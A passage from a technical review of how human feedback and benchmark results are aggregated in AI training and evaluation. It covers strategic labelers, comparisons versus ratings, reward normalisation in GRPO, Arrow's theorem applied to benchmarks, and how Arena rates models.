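where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term from growing when the number of labelers doubles, each needs about four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs about eight times as many in total. Even if all labelers have the same opinions, the factor k remains, as a price for taking medians over confidence sets.

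The first term is the difference between the median weights and the mean weights, and the mean weights determine total welfare. The preprint's proof relies on a lemma that the median of many independently drawn weights approaches their mean, which is true when opinions are symmetric around the average but not in general. Suppose that 60% of labelers give jokes a weight of −1 and 40% give them a weight of 2. The mean is 0.2, so total welfare is highest with as many jokes as possible. The median is −1 however many labelers there are, so the algorithm trains a model that jokes as little as possible (author's calculation).

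The claim that the algorithm approaches the best policy therefore requires both the box assumption and roughly symmetric opinions. The 1/k bound doesn't contradict this claim, because the elections used to prove the bound violate the box assumption.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results to decisions made in several steps, but their preprint contains no experiments. They don't cover rewards that aren't linear in the features or limits on which policies the developer can train, and leave both to future work.

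### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Another approach is to change how much each labeler counts over time. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have each labeler report a probability that the first of two responses is better. The system trains on the weighted average of these probabilities, releases the model, and learns from customers' experience which response was in fact better. It records a 1 if this was the first response and a 0 otherwise. Each labeler's weight for the next round is then

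new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where the error is the gap between her report and the recorded 0 or 1, and α sets how harshly the system punishes errors.

If a labeler believes that the probability is P and reports x, she expects a squared error of

(x − P)² + P(1 − P).

The second part doesn't depend on her report, so she keeps the most weight by reporting x = P. As with the quadratic lottery, a lie increases her expected loss in proportion to the square of the misstatement. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected error is 0.21 when she reports 70% and 0.30 when she reports 100%.

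Hao and Duan compare the system's total squared error with that of the most accurate labeler. If all labelers are weighted equally, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Their rule keeps it to the order of √T, so the average gap per round approaches zero. In simulations with a dataset of Reddit summaries, the weights came to reflect the labelers' accuracy. But both the labelers' opinions and the correct answers were random numbers, so the simulations did not test how people behave.

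The proof that honesty is best assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over all rounds. Hao and Duan justify this by saying that labelers want influence, but a labeler who wants a particular policy cares about what she does with her weight. In the last round, she has no future weight to lose, so she should report 0% or 100%. In earlier rounds, she has to balance influence now against weight later. With five labelers, 100 rounds and the value of α that Hao and Duan recommend, a labeler who reports 100% when she believes 70% loses about 1% of her weight per round compared with honesty. If she does so in every round, she can expect to enter the last one with a third of the weight she would have had if she had reported honestly (author's calculation). The prospect of this loss is a real deterrent for a patient labeler, but it only weakly deters someone who wants to influence the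 next release.

The same assumption explains why Hao and Duan find that taking the median doesn't guarantee truthful reports. In their model, a labeler wants the rule to select her own report, so everyone tries to guess where the median will be. The raters in the section on published scores want the result to be close to their own opinion, so they have no reason to guess.

The scheme also needs a correct answer to check against. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply it to questions such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, which a platform can later check against road sensors. They say such checks aren't available for generic crowdsourcing tasks. When customers' reactions serve as the correct answer, the scheme rewards labelers for predicting what customers will like, so a labeler who thinks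 customers are wrong about a response does best by not reporting her own opinion.

When no correct answer is known, a developer can estimate labelers' reliability from the labels alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference and jointly estimates these preferences and each labeler's pattern of errors. It aims to give less weight to careless or hostile labelers. But such a method may mistake a few labelers who sincerely disagree with the rest for unreliable ones. A labeler who knows how the method works can also gain weight by voting for the response they expect the majority to prefer.

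*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to filter and weight the votes of unvetted users. This should catch careless voters, but a strategic user could pass the filter by voting honestly when one response is plainly better and lying when the choice is close.

Developers can also pay people to report honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts VCG payments to people who compare options instead of reporting numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older peer-prediction schemes, which pay people for subjective answers that can't be checked immediately.

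### Do real labelers act strategically?

This literature offers little evidence that labelers report strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that "annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule", but it supports this with a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows only that labelers can have a reason to lie. A labeler who sees a few hundred pairs of responses and never learns how the developer combines her answers with other people's may not understand the rule.

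Hao and Duan give two real examples of misreporting in their 2026 paper. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie in screening questions about things such as their age group or the devices they own to get better-paid work. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over the platform's forecast. These examples make it plausible that labelers would lie for money or influence, although the workers lied about themselves to get a job and neither group was trying to steer a language model.

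There is better evidence that training data contain bad labels. Fujisawa (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, reports substantial noise in HH-RLHF and finds that removing the labels identified as wrong significantly improves alignment. But a wrong label isn't necessarily strategic, because the labeler may have been tired, misread the prompt or had a different idea of harmlessness. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore model labelers who choose how much effort to put in as well as whether to tell the truth.

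The remedy for inaccurate labels depends on their cause. If careless labelers choose at random, their errors tend to cancel out as the developer collects more comparisons, while lies that all favour the same result don't. A strategy-proof rule removes the reason for those lies, but it gives up some welfare for no benefit if nobody was going to lie.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, on the value judgments that matter most in training AI, people often answer without holding a real opinion or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people did both. All the theorems about misreporting compare a labeler's report with her true preference. If she had no preference before the developer asked, her answer is neither honest nor strategic, and no rule for combining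 answers can make it more informative.

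## What does training lose when ratings are reduced to comparisons?

Even when every labeler is honest, a comparison doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. "A is better than B" is the right answer both when B contains a spelling mistake and when B recommends a fatal dose. Ratings can distinguish the two cases if labelers score accurately, but people make mistakes when they give scores, so a developer has to weigh those mistakes against the information that comparisons omit.

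### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that a training method can't always find the model a developer likes best if it learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose model 1 gives the correct dose in reply to a medical question but writes a clumsy birthday poem, while model 2 writes a better poem but gets the dose wrong. No available model does both well. Two developers might weigh these differences as follows:

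| | Value of the correct dose | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a health app | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer of a greeting-card app | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer model 1's medical answer and model 2's poem when they compare the responses to each prompt. An algorithm that uses only these comparisons gets the same data from both developers, so it produces the same model for both. One of them would have preferred the other model. More comparisons don't help, because the developers agree on all of them.

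Adding up value across prompts requires a common unit, just as adding up raters' utilities does, and comparisons within a prompt don't supply one. Each developer has a single, consistent set of preferences, so disagreement among labelers doesn't cause this problem. A developer could get a common unit by asking which of two improvements on different prompts matters more.

The theorem matters only if training forces such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the model improved on average but did worse on 27% of them than before training. This fits their account, but some of the decline may be ordinary error in generalising from the training data.

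RLHF infers strength of preference by using the Bradley-Terry model to turn how often people choose each response into scores. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, and also a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one, so the model would treat these improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which doesn't show how often people would choose one over the other.

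The loss can be large. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume that a language model already has m strategies for answering prompts, and that training only decides which strategy it uses for which prompts. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, one strategy has to serve many of them. Suppose it can either answer maths problems directly or check every step, and can't tell in advance which problems are hard (author's calculation):

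| | Easy problem | Another easy problem | Hard problem | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Answering directly wins two of the three comparisons, although checking is worth more overall. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any starting model and any method of learning from comparisons, there are utilities for which the best available model achieves on the order of √m times the utility of the trained one. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and no errors.

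They see this as one reason RLHF has done less for reasoning than for following instructions. Labelers tend to prefer a clean solution to one that backtracks unnecessarily, so training suppresses backtracking, which helps on hard problems. A developer could tell labelers to ignore needless backtracking, but only if she already knew that backtracking was useful.

### Asking labelers for a price

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference by asking labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs from HH-RLHF and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. According to the labelers, naming a price took only about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better response.

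The prices look sensible in the two examples Whitfill and Slocum give. A full answer to a question about data structures is priced at 6.34 when the alternative is the error message "#NAME?". An account of the nuclear family that is slightly more formal and informative than the alternative is priced at 0.13.

Their training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), adjusts the model's implied scores r to match each stated price w by minimising

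(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)².

If the prices are accurate and cover every pair of responses to every prompt, fitting rewards this way leads to the model the developer likes best. Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

In the first experiment, labelers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the responses, named prices, and said which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, DPO favours the model that wins on more of them, while CDPO favours the one with the higher total price (author's calculation). CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because an indifferent labeler counts as a success for both.) So prices help predict which model people prefer, though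 probably by less than these numbers suggest, because Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

The second experiment was a simulation that treated a reward model's scores as the true values of responses. DPO used only which response scored higher, while CDPO used the exact difference in scores. CDPO raised the mean reward of Mistral-7B, a small open model, about 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But no human labeler could supply differences this exact, so the result shows how useful strength of preference would be if developers could measure it perfectly.

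The third experiment used the labelers' real prices to train the same small model:

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeler's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that labelers cared about most and worse on matters of style, as the theory predicts. But the absolute results are poor. Guessing would agree with labelers half the time, and both models lost to GPT-4's responses more than 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for departing from the starting model. With a penalty ten times weaker, CDPO agreed with labelers 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a penalty 2.5 times stronger, both agreed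 only 34% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment.

The labelers named prices that they did not have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real willingness to pay, but a labeler who wanted to steer the model could still inflate her prices. Their theory also concerns a single developer's preferences, whereas five people supplied the prices. On a separate test set, these labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

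### When users want different things

Comparisons also lose information when many people judge responses to one prompt. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. She picks x over y with probability

s(β(u(x) − u(y))), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

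A higher β means users choose more consistently. If a user picks her worst response over her best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Suppose that 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.7% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always picks A, and the second group picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so A wins 50% of its comparisons, as does every other response. If each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other responses, yet A's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other response (author's calculation). When there are many responses, a method that has to guess which is best will almost never pick A.

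Gölz and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of responses, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than this. The best possible average utility can exceed what a method achieves by a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The limit also applies when each user makes several comparisons, provided that the method assigns at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other one. The usual methods, including RLHF, meet this condition.

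The table shows the factor for different values of β, along with an upper limit on the loss from RLHF when there is no penalty for departing from the starting model (author's calculation from their formulas):

| Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Unavoidable factor | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

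More consistent users reveal less about how strongly they feel, because they choose the better response nearly every time, whether the difference is moderate or large. But the factors don't grow with the number of responses. The worst-case loss does grow when a rule uses only fixed rankings, so some randomness in people's choices helps.

One method achieves the unavoidable factor exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same distance of the starting model. To see why this limits the loss, write U for average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that x's chance of beating y exceeds 1/2 by at most

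β(U(x)/4 − c·U(y)), where c = (s(β) − 1/2)/β.

The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, so U(NLHF)/4 is at least c·U(best). The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4c) times that of the NLHF policy, or 2.34 times when β is 4.6.

RLHF can do much worse once training includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. Here is an example with β at 4.6, adapted from their proof (author's calculation):

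| | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

If labelers compare A and B almost exclusively with C, RLHF gives B a slightly higher score than A. This would be harmless if the model could learn to write C. But if the starting model hardly ever writes C, the penalty for departing from that model prevents this. Training then shifts the model from A to B, even though users would pick A over B 70% of the time and A's average utility is five times B's.

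In the worst case, this loss grows exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the loss has no limit. The exponential result holds only when labelers see responses very different from those the starting model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when a developer draws the pairs from the starting model.

### Are people better at comparing?

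These results show what a developer could gain from accurate measures of strength. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested how accurately people give scores in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people. Some gave a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors:

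| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
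| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often people disagreed. Comparisons did better in every task, though only slightly for taglines, which are the most like AI responses. They also took less time, partly because each comparison covers two items.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. This supports asking people for comparisons directly, but not collecting ratings and converting them into comparisons, which produced more errors than asking directly in all seven tasks.

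A score contains more information than a comparison, so comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give worse final estimates. For a fixed number of items, the squared error of those estimates shrinks at the same rate under both formats as people give more answers, so comparing is better only when its errors are sufficiently rare. Shah and colleagues advise developers to test both formats on a few items with known answers, but many prompts for language models have no known answer.

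Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence with AI responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they had people rate two responses on five-point scales and then say which was better. People still had a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons derived from ratings were also worse than those trained on comparisons people had made directly.

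Ratings and comparisons can even favor different responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of responses and found that they disagreed on about 60% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one format showed a tie and the other didn't. The two formats favored different responses in only 14% of all pairs. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. When four people compared the same pair, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, even counting it as half a match when just one side called it a tie.

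Bansal and colleagues then used judgments by GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model. The table shows how much this raised Alpaca's win rate against an older OpenAI model, in percentage points:

| | Human evaluators compared responses | Human evaluators rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
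| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Comparisons looked much better than ratings only when the evaluators also made comparisons. These models are long out of date, and the difference in the right-hand column is tiny. But the experiment suggests that a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate their advantage over ratings. Whitfill and Slocum's result on Arena-Hard doesn't have this weakness, because the method trained on prices won a test that uses comparisons.

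### Raters who use the scale differently

Scores can be more informative than rankings even if we know nothing about how raters use the scale, except that each gives higher scores to better responses. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Their result answers another argument for rankings, which is that one rater's 7 may be another's 4.

Wang and Shah consider two raters who each score one of two responses, assigned at random. Neither rater compares the two responses, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Suppose that A is better than B, that a lenient rater would give them 9 and 8, and that a strict rater would give them 4 and 2. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 9 for A and 2 for B. If the strict rater gets A, they are 4 for A and 8 for B. Picking the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better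 than guessing. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing in every such case.

A rule that uses chance can. It picks the response with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap))/2,

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and w is any function that rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as gap/(1 + gap). In the example, the rule picks A with probability 94% if the lenient rater scores it and 10% if the strict rater does. On average it is right 51.9% of the time (author's calculation).

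This always works because A's leads over B under the two assignments, counting a deficit as negative, have a positive sum. In the example, the leads are 7 and −4. Their sum equals the lead that the lenient rater would give A plus the lead that the strict rater would give it, here 1 + 2. So if the higher score is misleading under one assignment, the gap is larger under the other, where the higher score is correct. The rule is more likely to pick the higher-scored response when the gap is larger, so it is right more than half the time.

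This refutes the claim that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond rankings, but the improvement, from 50% to 51.9%, is small. Wang and Shah also assume that a rater's scores always match her ranking. They say this assumption suits careful work such as peer review better than small online tasks, where people answer quickly and their scores may contradict their rankings.

Developers more often try to correct for differences in scale. Standardising subtracts a rater's mean from each of her scores and divides the result by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores vary. This keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores. In the three-rater example, B still has the highest total after standardising, 0.52 to A's 0.35, whereas A won when the ratings were converted to Borda points (author's calculation).

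Standardising each rater's scores discards how generous she is and how much she thinks is at stake. Ratings of 10, 5 and 0 become the same as ratings of 6, 5 and 4. If raters score different responses, standardising also removes real differences in quality, since someone who happened to get bad responses looks like a harsh rater. With few scores per rater, the mean and standard deviation are unreliable. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

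Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. This changes how much each labeler influences a model trained on everyone's prices, but leaves each labeler's preferences the same.

### Comparisons with a stated strength

A compromise is to ask which response is better and by roughly how much. Wang and colleagues let labelers say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and coded these answers as m = 1, 2 or 3. They tried three ways of training a reward model on the results. If d is the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one, training minimises one of these losses:

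| Method | Loss | Effect of a stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log s(d) | None |
| Margin | −log s(d − m) | Asks for a larger gap between the scores |
| Scaled | −m·log s(d) | Makes the pair count more |

The regular loss keeps only the direction of each preference. If the better response already leads by 3 points, the margin loss is 0.13 for a "slightly better" pair and 0.69 for a "much better" pair, so training still widens the second gap. The scaled loss is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, as if the training data contained three copies of the "much better" pair (author's calculation). Both the margin loss and the scaled loss discard differences within a category and rely on the developer's assumption that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better".

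Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss, starting either from an ordinary language model or from a reward model that had already learned from helpfulness ratings. The table shows their scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score:

| | Starting from a language model | Starting from a ratings-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
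| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | |
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings alone did better than plain comparisons, and the best of these results came from combining ratings, comparisons and stated strength of preference. The differences are small, however, and RewardBench checks only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, not whether the gap between their scores is the right size. Trade-offs between prompts depend on the size of those gaps.

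The researchers also cleaned the data. For each pair, they averaged only the three most similar judgments, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart or if the average rounded to zero. This raised the measure of agreement between labelers from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it also removed many of the pairs on which people wanted different things.

### Normalising rewards within a group

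Strength of preference can also be lost after the reward model scores the responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The results determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

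Suppose that the model writes three responses to a medical prompt, where a mistake is serious, and three to a request for a poem, where little is at stake. The table shows the effect of different conversions (author's calculation):

| | Medical prompt | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10, 6, 0 | 5, 4.6, 4 |
| Mean subtracted | 4.67, 0.67, −5.33 | 0.47, 0.07, −0.53 |
| Mean subtracted, then divided by standard deviation | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |
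| Ranks | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |

Subtracting the mean discards only how good the responses to a prompt are overall, which doesn't matter for choosing among them. The gaps on the medical prompt are still ten times as large as those on the poem. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two prompts look equally important, but the middle response is still closer to the best than to the worst. Ranking the responses removes that difference in spacing too.

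Dividing by the standard deviation keeps prompts with large or badly calibrated rewards from dominating training. But it also removes the common unit across prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum collected prices to get. A developer who wants training to prioritize the correct dose over the better poem should subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation.

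## Should leaderboards and benchmarks average scores or ranks?

A benchmark tests many models on many tasks, and its designers have to combine the results into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A task on which model X scores 80% and model Y 70% is then like a rater who gives X an 8 and Y a 7. On other leaderboards, the raters are users or AI judges who read the models' responses.

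The theorems about strategy-proofness give no reason to convert benchmark scores to ranks, because they concern raters who misreport to influence the result, and benchmark tasks can't do this. The choice between averaging scores and ranks depends on whether the scores share a unit and on how easily the ranking changes for reasons unrelated to the models' quality.

### Mean scores and mean ranks

Many benchmarks average scores. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and a model's result is its mean accuracy.

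Other benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task. They may average a model's ranks, add up its Borda points, or average its win rate, which is the share of other models it beats. Without ties, these methods produce the same order, because a model in place r out of n gets n − r Borda points and beats n − r of the n − 1 other models. As in RLHF, Bradley-Terry ratings give the same order as the Borda count if voters compare every pair equally often. These ratings also work when each voter compares only a few pairs.

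Averaging scores requires a common unit, just as adding up raters' utilities does. Zhang and Hardt point out that even if every task reports accuracy, improvement may be easier on some tasks than on others, and the mean rewards progress on the easier ones more. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises the related question of whether a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another.

Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units but discards the size of the gaps between models. If five models score between 90.1% and 90.5% on one task and between 20% and 90% on another, coming last on either task has the same effect on a model's average rank.

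### A weak model that reverses the order of two others

Suppose that models X and Y compete on five tasks, and that a developer then adds a much weaker model, W (author's calculation):

| | Score on each of tasks 1–3 | Score on each of tasks 4–5 | Mean score | Mean rank without W | Mean rank with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 68 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | 66 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| W | 20 | 55 | 34 | | 2.6 |

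Without W, X is ahead of Y by mean score and by mean rank. Adding W doesn't change the scores of X or Y, so X still has the higher mean score. But on tasks 4 and 5, W scores between Y and X, which moves X from second place to third and gives Y the better mean rank.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found reversals like this in real data, in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The researchers ranked models on each subject by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Among 15 models tested on high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

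### Arrow's independence condition

Mean rank violates Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the overall order of two models to depend only on how each task orders those two.

Arrow proved in 1950 that this condition is very hard to satisfy. His theorem covers rules that combine each task's ranking of three or more models into one consistent overall ranking, whatever the task rankings are. If such a rule satisfies independence and always ranks X above Y when X beats Y on every task, then a single task determines the overall ranking.

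Majority voting between each pair of models satisfies independence, but it may not produce a consistent ranking. In MMLU's formal logic subject, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover mean scores, because they depend on the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that Arrow's setting ignores the size of these gaps, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 1,000. Strictly speaking, mean scores violate independence too, because the order of X and Y depends on how far apart they score on each task. But under mean scores a third model can't reverse the order of two others, which is what matters on a leaderboard that keeps adding models.

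A benchmark loses this advantage if it rescales each task so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the five-task example, adding W would change the result from X leading Y by 0.6 to 0.4 to Y leading X by 0.9 to 0.6 (author's calculation).

*Beyond Arrow* is partly a reply to Zhang and Hardt, who applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues argue that a benchmark doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings. If the rankings are single-peaked, for instance, majority voting produces no cycles. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU and found that the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 of them (41%), so a designer can check for this structure but can't assume it.

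### Do varied tasks make a ranking less stable?

Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and stability on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that average win rates. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models in the same order and 1 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. To test stability, they searched for changes that keep the models' order on each task but change the overall ranking as much as possible.

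On benchmarks that average scores, they calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of a task's correct ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion. On benchmarks that average win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added whichever of the others would reshuffle them most. The table shows three of the results for benchmarks that average scores:

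| | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for mean scores and 0.61 for win rates. The correlations between diversity and the largest move were 0.77 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing results, which they had to estimate, may have weakened the correlations for win rates.

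Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If X beats Y on every task, neither label noise nor an added model can put Y ahead. Two models can change places only if each beats the other on some task, and a more diverse benchmark has more such pairs. How close the models are may also matter. For OpenLLM, Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of several thousand models, and closely matched models are likely to change places both from task to task and after a small disturbance.

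It is also debatable whether the label noise is "irrelevant", because it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight, and the worst case could cut a task's weight to a hundredth of its original value. A milder test, in which every task kept at least half its labels, is more worrying for anyone who relies on OpenLLM, because few designers could explain why two tasks should count equally instead of one counting twice as much as the other. In that test, 13% of the pairs still changed order, and one model moved 45% of the maximum distance.

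The results don't show whether scores or ranks are more stable, because Zhang and Hardt tested each with a different kind of change. Adding a model doesn't change how existing models are ordered by mean score, and label noise doesn't change win rates if it preserves the order of models on each task.

### Ranking models by voting rules

Several researchers have proposed replacing the mean with a voting rule. Pierre Colombo and co-authors, in *What are the best systems?* (2022), use the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the task rankings. In the five-task example, the order X, Y, W disagrees with the tasks four times, fewer than any other order (author's calculation), so X stays ahead of Y. But by Arrow's theorem, the method can't always satisfy independence. When majorities form a cycle, the consensus has to go against one of them, so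 adding a model can still reverse the order of two others.

Colombo and co-authors report that their rankings were more reliable and robust than those based on the mean, and often put a different system first. The choice of rule therefore matters in practice, but there is no independent measure of the "best" system to show which ranking is right.

Finding the Kemeny consensus can take impractically long when there are many models. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the Borda count as a close approximation, but in the five-task example the Borda count puts Y first. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) also bases a method on the Borda count, for benchmarks where some models lack scores on some tasks. MTEB, a benchmark for models that represent texts as numbers, uses the Borda count directly.

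*Vote'n'Rank*, by Mark Rofin and co-authors, offers designers a choice of eight voting procedures. Lanctot and co-authors combine voting rules with game theory to evaluate general agents. Having more rules to choose from doesn't settle which one to use, and a developer could favour whichever rule puts her own model first.

### How Arena rates models

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous models. According to LMArena, the published software behind all its leaderboards fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with an extension that adjusts for the style of responses, and reweights the votes to treat models with few comparisons fairly. Arena gives each model a rank and the range of ranks that its margin of error allows. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it has also offered rankings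 by reward models built on millions of user preferences.

If the Bradley-Terry model described users' choices perfectly, the gap between two models' ratings would not depend on which other models took part, but real preferences may not fit it so well. If each task in the five-task example were a user who compared every pair once, X would be ahead before W joined and Y would be ahead afterwards, because Y beats W all five times and X beats it only three times (author's calculation). Reweighting can't prevent this reversal, because it only corrects for comparing some pairs more often than others.

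### False votes, extra votes and hidden models

Someone who wants to change a leaderboard can vote against her real opinion, cast many votes, or influence which models appear. Strategy-proofness concerns only the first of these.

Bradley-Terry ratings aren't strategy-proof, as rater 2 showed by lying about A and C. But on a leaderboard with millions of votes, one false ballot has almost no effect, and a user who doesn't know which model wrote each response can't easily tell which model her vote will help.

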